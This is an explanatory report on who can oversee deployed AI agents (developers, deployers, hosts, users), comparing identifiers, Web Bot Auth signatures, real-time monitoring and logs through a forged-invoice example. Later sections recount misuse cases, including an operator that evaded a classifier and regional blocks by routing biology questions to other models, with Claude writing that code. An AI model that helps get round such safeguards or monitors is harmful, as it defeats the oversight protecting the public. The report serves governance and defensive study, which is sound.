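# Who Oversees a Deployed AI System: Developers, Deployers and Users under Hosted and Open Release

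## Who runs an AI system, and how systems reach their users

Oversight of a deployed AI system means checking what the system does once people use it, and stopping it, correcting it or answering for it when something goes wrong. Who can do this depends largely on who runs the system. Some companies keep a model on their own servers, and customers reach it through an app or an API, an interface that lets one program call another. Other companies publish the model's weights, the billions of numbers it learned in training, so anyone with suitable hardware can download and run it. Anthropic keeps the weights of its Claude models closed. The Chinese company Moonshot publishes the weights of its Kimi models. According to the CBS News article *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, people can misuse an open-weight model without the company knowing.

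The matter has grown more pressing with AI agents, systems that pursue a goal over many steps and act through outside tools with little human direction. An agent can book a trip, send an email or pay a bill, and may take several such steps before anyone looks. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) asked what regulators, companies and the public would need to know about agents to govern them, and who could supply that information. They define visibility as information about "where, why, how, and by whom" AI agents are used, and distinguish it from explainability, which concerns why a model produced a particular output.

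Chan and colleagues start by observing that a company that runs an agent for other people can already see the agent's inputs and outputs, because both pass through its systems. The company can therefore attach identifiers to the outputs, monitor activity as it happens and keep logs, which are the measures they go on to assess. The researchers also note that a company may choose not to collect or store inputs, out of respect for its customers' privacy.

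The usefulness of the observation depends on how many agents run through such companies. In 2024 Chan and colleagues expected a substantial fraction to do so, partly because the most capable models were available only that way and partly because a hosted service is often more convenient than running a system oneself. The convenience argument still holds, but the capability argument is weaker now. Moonshot concedes that Kimi K3, its most powerful open-weight model, trails the top models from Anthropic and OpenAI, but CBS News reports that the company also found it beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at rebuilding software projects from scratch.

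Two years later, there were still no clear answers about who develops the most impactful agents or in which domains they operate, according to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer et al., 2026). The index compiles details of 30 widely used agent products to begin filling the gap.

### The actors

A developer trains a model or builds another part of an AI system. OpenAI is the developer of GPT-4. Chan and colleagues also count the people behind AutoGPT as developers. AutoGPT is a program that gives a language model a high-level goal and has it repeatedly produce reasoning, a plan, a criticism of the plan and an action until it reaches the goal. Software of this kind, known as scaffolding, can turn a model that answers questions into an agent, which is why its makers count as developers.

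A deployer runs an AI system and serves it to users. Chan, in the blog version of *Visibility into AI Agents*, gives OpenAI and Anthropic as examples, and both run models they developed themselves. The developer and deployer can also be different companies, as when Microsoft puts OpenAI's models, including GPT-4, into its own products. A deployer may offer a finished agent or only a model, to which customers add their own scaffolding.

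The user is the person or organisation that gives the system its instructions, such as an employee of the Spanish bank BBVA who types a request into ChatGPT. A user who runs a system on their own machines is also the deployer.

Other companies can operate between or alongside these parties. A compute provider rents out the hardware on which a system runs, as Google does through Google Cloud. An inference host runs open-weight models made by others and sells access to them. TextCortex, for instance, sells EU-hosted API access to other firms' models, including GLM 5.1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. A model repository, of which Hugging Face is the best known, stores weights for download and need not run the models. A tool provider operates an outside system that an agent uses. When OpenAI let customers build agents that work with Google Drive, Google became a tool provider to those agents. A tool provider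 sees only the part of an agent's activity that reaches its own service. A flight-booking site, for example, has a record of the ticket the agent bought but not of the conversation that led to the purchase.

One company often has several of these roles. Microsoft develops software, deploys other companies' models and provides compute, so what it can see depends on which role it is acting in.

### Two meanings of "deployer"

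The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, defines "deployer" differently. According to the European Commission's online edition of *Article 3*, a deployer is a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. The company that Chan and colleagues call the deployer is usually what the Act calls a provider, a party that develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name or trademark. In an example from the European Commission's *Scope and objectives*, the developer of a CV-screening tool is the provider and a bank that uses the tool is the deployer. Lawmakers amended the Act in 2026 without changing either definition, as shown in the consolidated text of July 2026 in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions,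 AI literacy*.

In December 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that BBVA would extend ChatGPT Enterprise, the business version of its chatbot, to all 120,000 of the bank's employees. OpenAI runs and serves the system, so Chan and colleagues would call OpenAI the deployer and BBVA a user. Under the Act, BBVA is the deployer and OpenAI is the provider, as OpenAI describes itself in *A Primer on the EU AI Act* (2024).

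The claim that deployers can see all inputs and outputs applies to OpenAI, but not to BBVA, which is a deployer in the EU sense. The bank sees only what its own systems record and what OpenAI's product shows it.

BBVA's role depends on the product. The bank also offers its customers a virtual assistant called Blue, which uses OpenAI models. Serving this system to the public makes BBVA a deployer in Chan and colleagues' sense. BBVA is probably also a provider under the Act, because OpenAI points out that a company that integrates a model into its own AI system can become a provider by putting its trademark on the result.

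A company can be both provider and deployer of the same system. According to *Responsible AI in Business* (2026), a firm that runs a language model on its own servers for its employees generally counts as a provider too, even when it makes no substantial changes to the model. Article 3 supports that reading because its definition of "putting into service" includes supply for a company's own use.

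The Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that an agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and, because it usually has some kind of interface, will count as an AI system. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) accordingly distinguishes the provider of the model, the provider of the system that integrates it, and the deployer that uses the system. From here on, "deployer" alone has Chan and colleagues' meaning, and the EU sense always appears with the Act's name.

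### From internal use to open weights

People often describe AI systems as either open or closed. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) instead describes six levels: fully closed, staged release, hosted access, cloud or API access, downloadable, and fully open. Solaiman worked at Hugging Face, which has an interest in openness, but covers its drawbacks as well as its benefits: more open systems are easier for outsiders to audit and study, but their risks are harder for anyone to control. The evidence came from systems that companies announced between 2018 and 2022, so the gradient is now partly out of date. A current version runs from internal use through apps, APIs and cloud resale to gated downloads and open weights.

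At the closed end, a company uses its own system only internally, so it is the developer, deployer and user. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it (Pistillo, 2025, *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*), and Anthropic's staff used Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 before the public could. Chan and colleagues count internal use as deployment. Pistillo considers it still an open question whether the AI Act covers internal use.

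With an app, the deployer runs everything and the user gets a text box or similar interface. Midjourney, for example, let people generate images through a bot on the chat service Discord. An API gives customers more freedom, because their own software can call the model thousands of times and they can use the replies as they like. The deployer still runs the model, though, and Solaiman notes that it can track users, watch for risky behaviour and limit how fast they send requests. Solaiman put cloud access and API access on the same level. They are worth separating when a cloud company resells a closed model, as Microsoft does with OpenAI's models on Azure, because a second company then stands between the developer and the customer.

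The next step is to let others download the weights. In a gated download, the developer chooses who may have them. Solaiman judged gating unreliable as a technical barrier because recipients can pass the files on, but granted that it is still some obstacle. Weights can also leak before the developer releases them. In 2022 Stability AI first hosted its image generator Stable Diffusion and planned to release the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days. With open weights, anyone can download the files, and the developer no longer controls who runs them. A fully open release adds the remaining components, such as the training data. The research collective EleutherAI released its language model GPT-J this way.

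In Solaiman's data, the large companies mostly kept their models closed or nearly so, while small organisations with a founding commitment to openness published theirs. That pattern no longer holds. OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind all now offer open-weight models, according to CBS News, so a developer may be able to closely monitor the use of one of its models but not another.

Publishing a model's weights does not determine who will run it. A large model needs expensive hardware, which many firms that are free to download one do not have. *Beyond Release* (2025) therefore distinguishes release from access, and considers separately the resources people need and a system's usability and usefulness. Inference hosts run open-weight models for paying customers, who use them through an API on the host's servers, much as they would use a closed model. The term "open-weight" therefore describes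 what the developer has published, but does not identify who operates the copy that a given user relies on.

### One purchasing agent in four arrangements

In a hypothetical case, a wholesaler uses an AI agent to handle purchasing. The agent reads email from suppliers, checks invoices against orders and instructs the bank to pay. Staff approve only payments above a certain size. A fraudster emails in a copy of a regular supplier's invoice with the account number changed, and the agent pays it. The wholesaler finds out weeks later, when the real supplier asks for its money.

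Agents that buy stock already exist, and people have already persuaded them to make deals that lost money. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic had Claude run a small office vending machine. Claude found products and managed the stock reasonably well, but it sold novelty metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them, and finished the month at a loss. A later version did much better in Anthropic's offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal*'s headquarters it lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5. The people dealing with Claude were playful office workers, not criminals, and the experiment doesn't show how often a business agent would pay a forged invoice. It does show that a loss like the wholesaler's can happen without any unusual malfunction.

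The wholesaler could have set up its agent in any of four ways.

| Arrangement | Who trained the model | Who runs the model | Who runs the agent software |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The developer's own agent product | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| 2. A closed model through a cloud platform | The developer | The cloud platform | The wholesaler |
| 3. An open-weight model on an inference host | A developer that published the weights | The inference host | The wholesaler |
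| 4. The same open-weight model on the wholesaler's own machines | The same developer | The wholesaler | The wholesaler |

In arrangement 1 the wholesaler is only a customer, much as BBVA is with ChatGPT Enterprise. One company trained the model, built the agent and operates both. Chan and colleagues' observation fits this arrangement best.

In arrangement 2, the wholesaler's programmers wrote the scaffolding, the software that reads the mailbox and calls the bank. The model runs on the cloud platform's servers and exchanges text with the scaffolding. The wholesaler is both a developer and a user because it built part of the system. The cloud platform deploys the model but not the whole agent.

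Arrangement 3 looks almost the same to the wholesaler, which uses the same software and still pays for API access. But the company providing the API did not train the model and may have no dealings with the developer that did.

In arrangement 4, the wholesaler has downloaded the weights from a repository and runs them on its own hardware, so it is its own deployer. That would still be true if it rented servers, but a compute provider would again be involved.

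The forged invoice and the payment are the same in every arrangement. For each one, the questions are who could have noticed the changed account number before the money was sent, who could have held back the payment, and who could reconstruct afterwards how the agent came to make it.

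## Three ways to make a system's activity visible: identifiers, monitoring and logs

Chan and colleagues assess three measures that bear on the wholesaler's questions. An agent identifier is a mark on an agent's outputs or requests that shows an agent is involved, and possibly which one. Real-time monitoring automatically checks an agent's activity as it happens, so that a company can stop a bad step. An activity log records an agent's inputs and outputs for people to consult afterwards. Before the measures are adopted, the researchers want more work on how feasible they are and on the harm they could do, particularly to privacy.

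### Identifiers and agent cards

Identifiers extend the older idea of a watermark, a hidden or visible mark in generated text, images or audio. Watermarks do not help with an agent's actions, such as sending a payment instruction, so Chan and colleagues want marks that suit every kind of output.

The designer of an identifier has to choose which outputs will carry it. An image can hold a watermark, though a hostile user may find it easy to remove. A request to another company's API can carry a header, a labelled line sent with it. The choice also depends on how important the output is. Chan and colleagues suggest that every purchase may merit an identifier, while requests for computing power might need one only above a certain size. The wholesaler's agent could mark its orders and payment instructions and leave its internal notes unmarked.

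The designer must also decide who can see the mark. In a financial transaction, that could be the bank, the other party, the company that provides the bank's API, or any combination of them. Other agents may also need to see it if people want to trace problems that arise when agents interact.

An identifier could show only that some AI agent took part, which is enough for someone who wants to know whether they are dealing with a person. Or it could point to a particular agent, so that an investigator can connect an action with that agent's user, developer and deployer. Chan and colleagues think that unique identifiers may need cryptography to prove where an agent came from.

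A unique identifier may be little more than a serial number, so the researchers propose linking it to an agent card, a file of information about the agent. Part of the card would describe the underlying system, including test results, earlier incidents and whether the model is a modified version of another. Another part would describe the copy in use: the goal its user gave it, its tools and permissions, whether a person or another agent started it, how long it will run and how easily a human can supervise it. The card could also name the user, the developers, the compute provider and the people the agent has dealt with. A regulator who received complaints about an agent running financial scams could take the identifier from a transaction, look up the card and ask the deployer to investigate or shut the agent down.

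A more detailed card is more useful, but it is also more intrusive and can help people who would misuse it. If the wholesaler's card listed the amount above which staff must approve a payment, its bank could spot payments that broke the rule. But a fraudster with access to the card could keep forged invoices below that amount.

A simpler card is in draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026) describes a file in which an operator can publish an agent's identity, purpose, expected request rate and cryptographic keys.

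### From declared to signed identity

An identifier is only useful if others can trust it. The traditional one on the web is the user-agent string, a header in which a program gives its own name, but anyone can enter any name there. Websites also check the internet address a request comes from, but many agents run on rented cloud machines. Meunier and Major (2026) point out in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* that little then ties the address to the company renting the machine. OpenAI cautions in *IP egress ranges* that its published addresses identify a network it operates, not a specific user or workspace.

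In August 2025 the programmer Simon Willison looked at the headers that ChatGPT's agent sent. The user-agent string named the Chrome browser, but another header gave ChatGPT's web address and came with a cryptographic signature.

That signature follows a scheme called Web Bot Auth, which Meunier, of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, and Major, of Google, are drafting as a standard. An agent's operator holds a private key and publishes the matching public key at a web address it controls. The agent's software uses the private key to sign chosen parts of each request, which must include the site it is contacting. The request then carries three extra headers: the signature, a list of the parts it covers with its creation and expiry times, and the address of the public key. The website fetches the key, checks that the signature matches and can keep the key for later visits. It can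 then recognise requests signed under that address and limit or block them, much as it would with an IP address today.

Meunier and Major note that a valid signature shows only that someone holding a key published at that address signed those parts of the request. It doesn't show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. The scheme is meant for honest operators who want websites to recognise them, so it doesn't stop an operator from abandoning its address and setting up another.

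The minimum signature covers the site but not the page or the message content, so anyone who intercepts a request can reuse the signature on that site until it expires. The draft recommends a limit of 24 hours, and Cloudflare suggests about a minute, according to Rijo's *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (2026). If someone steals a key, the operator can only delete it from the published list and wait for each website to refresh its copy.

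Adoption has been quick but patchy. The IETF's working group took on the draft on 1 September 2026, and it is not yet a standard. OpenAI signs requests from the cloud browser in ChatGPT Work, according to its *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*. Amazon signs browser traffic from its agent-building service. Google signs only some requests and advises websites to keep checking addresses and user-agent strings, according to its *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)*. Meta began signing some requests from its Muse agent around 12 October, but few were signed by the end of that month, according to Rijo's *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (2026).

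Whether an agent signs its requests to websites can depend on where it runs. In *Des agents silencieux sont déjà présents sur votre site*, Maynard reports that OpenAI's personal agent, dots, signs its requests when it works in the cloud but not when it works on the customer's own computer. Maynard works for Akamai, which sells security services to websites, and so has an interest in the problem. But Maynard also quotes OpenAI's own advice that customers whose cloud browser gets blocked should have the agent use their connected computer.

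Even a perfect signature from a service like ChatGPT doesn't show which of its millions of users sent a request. Cloudflare gives the example of a personal assistant called Ezra who runs errands for four clients, which is retold in Biometric Update's *Cloudflare, Tools for Humanity propose identity framework for AI agent access*. If one client has been guessing passwords through Ezra, a bank can only ban Ezra, and the other three clients lose access too.

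How specific an identifier should be, Chan and colleagues' third design choice, is therefore still in dispute. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) describes a way for a website to separate wanted from unwanted traffic without connecting a request to a particular sender. A "Hashed User ID", covered in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026), lets a site act against one account behind a shared agent. At the other extreme, x401, a protocol from the identity company Proof, lets a website ask for the verified legal identity of the person behind an agent and evidence of what that person approved (PYMNTS, *Proof launches x401 so AI agents can prove who they represent*).

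### Real-time monitoring

An identifier doesn't stop anything by itself, but monitoring can. Suppose the wholesaler's agent has read the forged invoice and is about to pay it. The model writes a request to use the payment tool, giving the recipient, account number and amount, and the scaffolding passes the request to the bank. A monitor between the model and the bank checks the request before it goes out. The monitor may be a list of fixed rules or another AI model trained to spot problems. Depending on the result, the system sends the request, blocks it or holds it for a person to review.

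Chan and colleagues compare the last option to a bank suspending an account when it suspects fraud. They suggest that a deployer could pause a large transaction until it has checked that the user approves. Monitors make mistakes, so the researchers also suggest letting users ask for a human review when a monitor gets in the way of their agent.

Monitoring has to be automatic because agents act too quickly, and there are too many of them, for people to read every request. The deployer can monitor requests without storing them. Chan and colleagues give the example of a messaging service whose filter deletes a harmful message immediately without storing the conversation. Monitoring without storage matters to businesses that don't want a supplier holding their confidential data. By 2024, some cloud companies offered certain customers language models with no logging while still monitoring for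 abuse, although Google's version kept logs for 72 hours.

A monitor needs something to compare a request with, such as a running total for a spending cap or a record of usual payments for a rule about unusual ones. The deployer therefore usually has to store some information, but not a history of everything the agent did.

Monitoring's main weakness is that it catches only what the monitor can recognise at that moment. It suits clear rules, such as a ban on a certain tool, a limit on each user's activity or a block on sending out sensitive information. It can also detect anomalies and signs that an agent is gaining unusual influence, such as heavy use of computing power or a large number of sub-agents (agents it starts to do part of its work).

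Some harms are hard to see in any single action. Chan and colleagues describe an agent that screens CVs, interviews candidates, makes the hiring decisions and then assesses how the new employees perform. If it is biased, each rejection may look reasonable, and the pattern will appear only across many decisions. It is similarly hard to spot agents at rival companies raising prices together. For this case, they suggest combining information from several agents, using identifiers to work out which ones dealt with each other, and flagging the group if their prices move too closely together. That is harder than checking one payment, since there may be no company that sees all the agents.

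A service that receives requests from an AI agent can check them itself. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for managers from the consultancy Public Digital, recommends that the service verify who sent each important request, check that the customer's permission covers that exact action and then apply its own limits, such as a spending cap or a fresh confirmation from the customer. If the request passes, the service carries it out and issues a receipt that the customer can use to challenge the action. Loosemore expects a hijacked agent to ignore its permissions, so the service needs its own limits.

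Google says websites that need to respond quickly can answer a request first, verify its signature afterwards, and apply any penalty to later requests from the same source. That is reasonable for a web page, but verifying the signature after making a bank transfer would be too late.

### Activity logs

Logs help answer questions that come up later. At a minimum, a log records certain inputs and outputs, such as the user's instructions, the requests the agent sent to outside tools and the replies it got. Chan and colleagues suggest that logs could also include the agent's written reasoning, its criticism of its own work, how it manages its memory and changes to the model's weights. Different people need different parts of the log. A user puzzled by an agent's behaviour might look at its memory, while an accident investigator would probably start with the tool calls.

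The deployer and the tool provider can each log different information. The deployer's log may be better for understanding how a tool affected the agent's overall behaviour, and the tool provider's for understanding the tool's own effects. Tool providers also have an incentive to keep logs, because they can use them to find abuse and improve their service.

A log can range from a summary or sample of an agent's actions to a complete record. Chan and colleagues think a regulator might require complete logs for agents in high-risk settings. Detailed logs cost more to keep and analyse, and they hold more private information. A full log of the purchasing agent would include the wholesaler's prices, its suppliers' bank details and whatever else was in the mailbox.

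How long to keep logs is a separate choice. Chan and colleagues think logs may have to be kept long after an agent has finished its work, because damage may appear much later, as with the hiring agent. They also think investigators may need to join the logs of two agents when the second in effect continues the first, for example when a user starts a new agent with the old one's instructions and memory.

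Sub-agents create a similar problem within a single task. Suppose the purchasing agent has one sub-agent read invoices and another pay them. The payer's log would show an instruction from the main agent with an account number in it, but only the reader's log would show that the number came from an email. To connect the two logs, an investigator would need to know that both sub-agents existed and which agent had started them. In 2024, Chan and colleagues noted that there were no methods for determining when one agent had created another.

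Logs can also improve monitoring. Once the wholesaler has traced its loss to a changed account number, it can add a rule that holds any later payment whose account number has changed.

### How the measures compare on the forged invoice

The measures differ in who learns something and when, as well as in what they expose.

| Measure | What people can learn | Who can learn it | When | What it exposes |
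|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent identifier | That an agent is involved, and possibly which one and for whom it acts | Whoever the designer lets see it, such as a bank or website | When the request or output arrives | From almost nothing to the user's identity and goals |
| Real-time monitoring | That a step breaks a rule or looks unusual | The company running the check, and anyone it alerts | Before or during the step | Everything the monitor reads, though the company need not keep it |
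| Activity log | What led to an action and what followed | Whoever holds the log, and anyone to whom they give access | Afterwards, for as long as the log exists | Everything in the record, for as long as it exists |

More information generally means more intrusion, but Chan and colleagues suggest that access to records can vary in detail, from overall statistics to records with names removed to fully identifiable records. It can also vary in quantity, from all records to single records released for a good reason. A regulator who wants to know how many supplier payments agents make doesn't need to read the wholesaler's email. The basic idea is to collect more where the risk is higher. Chan and colleagues think that agents trading on financial markets may need monitoring at least as strict as that of human traders.

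Of the three measures, an identifier would have helped the wholesaler least. The bank would have learned that an agent had sent the payment request, and perhaps whose agent it was. That would not have exposed the fraud, because the agent really was the wholesaler's and its signature would have been genuine. A minimal Web Bot Auth signature also wouldn't cover the account number if the number was in the body of the request, as is usual for a payment. An identifier could still have helped indirectly, because a bank that knew it was dealing with software could have asked a person to confirm the payment before sending money to a new account.

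Proof's x401 goes further by having the person sign the payment terms. If the agent then changes the amount or the recipient, the signature no longer matches. This would protect the wholesaler from an agent that altered a payment after approval. But here the account number was wrong from the start, so an employee who approved the payment without checking the number would have validly signed a transfer to the fraudster.

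Of the three, only monitoring could have stopped the payment, and only with the right rule. A limit on payment size would not have flagged a copy of a regular invoice, and a list of permitted tools would not have helped because paying suppliers was the agent's job. A rule that compared the account number with the one on file would have flagged the difference. Suppliers do sometimes change banks, so the sensible response would have been to hold the payment while someone called the supplier on a number already known to be right.

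A log would have shown how the loss happened, though it would not have prevented it. With it, the wholesaler could have traced the account number from the payment back to the email, checked whether the agent had noticed the change, and looked for other payments to the same account. The bank's records would show where the money went but nothing about the email. The wholesaler found out only weeks later, so a log kept for 72 hours would already have been deleted.

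### What 30 agent products documented

The best survey of how much of this companies provide is *The 2025 AI Agent Index*. Staufer and colleagues started with 95 candidate products and kept 30 that were highly autonomous, publicly available, usable without programming skills and significant in the market or to the public. Seven researchers filled in 45 fields for each product, and at least one other person reviewed every entry. The researchers relied on public information as of 31 December 2025 and did not test the agents' behaviour. Companies had four weeks to correct the entries but commented substantively on only four of the 30 agents. The counts below therefore measure what companies documented, which may be less than what they did.

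For 21 of the 30 agents, the researchers found no documented practice of disclosing by default that the agent is an AI. Makers of business platforms generally left the decision to disclose to their customers. If the wholesaler had built its agent on such a platform, it would have had to decide whether to tell suppliers that they were corresponding with software.

Only seven agents had published stable user-agent strings and IP address ranges that websites could use to verify them. Six used browser-like user-agent strings and home or local IP addresses, which made them look like human visitors. ChatGPT Agent was the only one that signed its requests, but this finding is already out of date because Web Bot Auth, a method for signing requests, has spread in 2026.

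The paper lists 25 agents with no published internal safety results. Its chart of empty fields shows only 21 with nothing under safety evaluations, probably because some companies described their testing without giving results. For 23 agents, the paper found no information about testing by outsiders. According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, 13 of the agents showed the highest levels of autonomy, and only four of those had safety evaluations of the agent itself. Tests of the underlying model are a poor substitute because, as Staufer explained in the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, behaviour that matters for safety also depends on an agent's planning, tools, memory and policies.

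The monitoring figures need the most care. Twelve agents offered no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user reached a limit, but this field mostly covers what users can see about their own use. Claude Code's entry, for example, records only that users can see how much of the model's working memory they have filled. Ten agents gave users a detailed trace of their actions and reasoning, and six summarised the reasoning and left out the detailed tool calls. For many of the business platforms, the researchers could not tell whether customers could monitor individual runs. None of these counts covers checks that companies run on their own servers, which public documents may not mention.

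## What a company that hosts an AI system can see and do

The checks that companies run on their own servers are the basis of a simple argument about responsibility. Its conclusion is that the company hosting an AI system should have the main duty to oversee it, and it has four premises:

1. The company sees what goes into the system and what comes out.
2. It can act at once on what it sees, by warning the user, pausing or limiting the system, banning an account, changing the safeguards or withdrawing the model.
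3. Nobody else can do this as cheaply.
4. Enough AI use passes through hosting companies for their oversight to matter.

The hosting company may be the developer, a cloud platform or an inference host, as in the wholesaler's first three arrangements. The premise that a host can see how a system is used comes from Chan and colleagues. Whether enough use passes through hosts for oversight depends on how far open-weight models have spread since they wrote.

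The argument also depends on the unstated assumption that a duty should fall on whoever can most easily prevent the harm. Someone could accept all four premises and still think that the user who causes harm should be held responsible, or that a company should not read its customers' messages.

### What the company sees and what it understands

When the wholesaler's agent reads the forged invoice, the text passes through the host's servers. The host learns something from it only if it checks the text and the monitor, or the person the monitor alerts, detects the problem. They would probably miss the forgery, because the invoice is a copy of a genuine one and nothing in it shows that the account belongs to a fraudster.

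Some customers buy terms under which the host keeps none of their data, and others reach the model through a reseller. Even customers without these arrangements expect some privacy. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) gives the example of Duolingo Max, a language-learning app that uses GPT-4. Both Duolingo and the company hosting the model receive learners' data. Users and app makers often expect the host not to look at this data, although it may still process it anonymously for safety or commercial reasons.

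*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), collects the difficulties people face in monitoring AI systems in use. It draws on a review of 87 papers and three workshops held in April and May 2025, the largest with 157 attendees. The researchers did not measure how common each difficulty is, and the workshop quotations come from anonymous notes.

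Many of the difficulties are in understanding the data a company already has. Logs are scattered across many machines, which makes it hard to reconstruct one agent's activity. Analysing long agent tasks is expensive, and experts are hard to hire. Workshop attendees added that many organisations do not look for violations of their own terms of service. Companies can also learn little from usage data about why someone is using a system. Rao and colleagues give the example of Clio, Anthropic's tool for finding patterns in how people use Claude, which cannot establish a user's intentions with certainty.

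Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a case of misuse that a company could have missed even if it had read everything. A studio based in China used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to play most of the people on them, while advertising the service as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 invented personas talking with at least 25,000 people, in roughly 2.36 million messages. The studio's instructions to Claude resembled those for an ordinary companion app, and no single conversation showed the deception or how the studio made money.

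The forger who wrote to the wholesaler could also have been an AI company's customer. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes scammers who used ChatGPT to write messages that might be more engaging and sound less foreign than older scams. A polite note that appears to come from a supplier and gives new bank details would also look harmless to the company hosting the model.

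A host also can't see what happens beyond its servers. Anthropic found a group in northern Yemen using Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The group test-fired a guided rocket, and within hours it was back using Claude to work out why the test had failed. Without that conversation, Anthropic probably wouldn't have known about the launch. A company that hosts only the model behind the purchasing agent sees the payment request the model wrote, but it can't tell whether the bank paid unless the wholesaler's software passes the result back to the model.

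A company also cannot see what its customers do on other services. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), threat activity is seldom limited to one platform, and some of the people behind it use several AI models. The dating studio used another company's model to suggest replies to the real people it had hired, and a third model to make profile images. In another of Anthropic's cases, a developer in China who was building software for suppressing air defences ran a separate model on an internal network alongside Claude. Each host may see only a part of such a project that looks harmless.

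Companies can learn more from the data they do have. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses reasoning models to find unknown faults from the way users respond. If an employee told the purchasing agent that it had paid the wrong account, a method like this might pick up the complaint, though not in time to prevent the loss.

Users can also reveal more than they mean to. A scientist who was redesigning toxins for a national research programme asked Claude to keep the descriptions in progress reports vague. Anthropic learned about the project and the wish to obscure it, which a government reading the finished reports would not have learned. A company that hosts an AI system can therefore see what users write, but it can recognise harm mainly when the harm shows in the text.

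### What companies have done about misuse

The best evidence on whether hosts can act comes from the customers they have caught misusing their systems. OpenAI disrupted and reported over 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025, according to its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). Anthropic's latest report covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, ranging from espionage to fraud. The companies choose which cases to publish, and Anthropic describes its own as notable examples, not typical misuse. Outsiders can't work out what share of misuse the companies catch, because nobody knows how much they miss.

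Anthropic's five biology cases give the most detail on how detection works. In May 2026 a classifier, a program that sorts requests into types, blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants proposed to alter chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, and study changes that affect how it spreads and evades immunity. Such work can help vaccine makers, but it can also make a virus more dangerous, and the applicants planned to do it at a military research institute. The classifier had blocked every exchange about the application, but the combination of risky research and a military setting worried Anthropic's staff enough to investigate.

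They traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer its models. The platform sent its traffic through the United States to get around the regional block and used a service with no data retention to hide the scientists' requests. But its programmers also used Claude outside that service, through resellers and fake accounts, and referred to the scientists as customers sensitive to the classifier's blocks.

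Before the end of May, Anthropic banned the accounts it had linked to the platform, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and shared its findings with governments and affected AI companies. The investigation therefore took a month at most. The operator returned within days, and within weeks was using consumer subscriptions under new identities to develop the platform.

The operator then changed the software to send biology questions to other companies' more permissive models, and added a test that failed if such a question reached Claude. Claude wrote much of this code, which the operator presented as a fix for excessive refusals. The chikungunya research also continued, and Claude helped edit the write-ups. The classifier had stopped Claude from helping with the original application, but the bans delayed the operator very little.

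The other four cases show where the classifier's limits lie.

| Research | How the researcher used Claude | What the classifier did |
|---|---|---|
| Adapting bird flu to mammals | Thousands of messages over several weeks, on study design, data analysis and editing | Blocked high-risk requests on stronger models, which left the researcher with Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 |
| How poxviruses evade immunity | Drafted a complete grant application in about an hour with Claude Opus 5, through a reseller | Did not block the work, which focused on weakening the virus |
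| Venoms as a source of medicines | Built a catalogue of toxins and a system for optimising them | Let most of the work through |
| Redesigning toxins for a national programme | Several computational projects and quarterly progress reports | Let most of the work through |

The classifier let the toxin work through by design. Anthropic built it to keep novices away from known weapons capable of catastrophe, but these were experts studying new compounds that could become medicines or poisons. Anthropic banned both researchers in May 2026 on the grounds that they had evaded its regional restrictions, not that their biology was dangerous. Anthropic doesn't claim that any of the scientists intended harm. A separate review of 30 days of activity associated with what Anthropic calls adversarial state institutions found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

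Anthropic concludes that it needs to know who its users are, retain some data and offer its strongest biological capabilities only to vetted people. That conclusion suits a company that sells access to closed models. The estimate that the weaker models gave the bird flu researcher only limited help is also Anthropic's own. But the cases support a more modest point that CBS News also makes, that Anthropic could find this activity partly because it oversees the system its models run on.

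A host can also change what every customer is able to do. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with tighter limits on biology than its earlier models had, and it recently added classifiers for high-yield explosives and weapons development. A host can withdraw a model as well. The bird flu researcher moved to Haiku 4.5 after Anthropic retired Sonnet 4. Anthropic retired it as an old model, not in response to misuse, but a host can also withdraw a model in an emergency. An attendee at one of the NIST workshops described open-weight models, by contrast, as "impossible to retract."

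Banning an account doesn't undo what its owner has already built. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a surveillance system for the state intelligence service, covering about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic banned the account, which stopped the consultant's development work with Claude, but the finished system runs on local machines with a local model, so the ban didn't affect it.

Detection can also be slow. Criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters used one stolen API key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The account belonged to a victim, so banning its owner would have punished the wrong party.

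The wholesaler is an honest customer too, and banning it would do nothing about the forged invoice. It needs a warning or a pause. If one company runs the whole agent, it can hold the payment until an employee confirms it. A company that hosts only the model can withhold the payment request or attach a warning to it, but what happens next depends on the wholesaler's own software.

### One safeguard update or thousands

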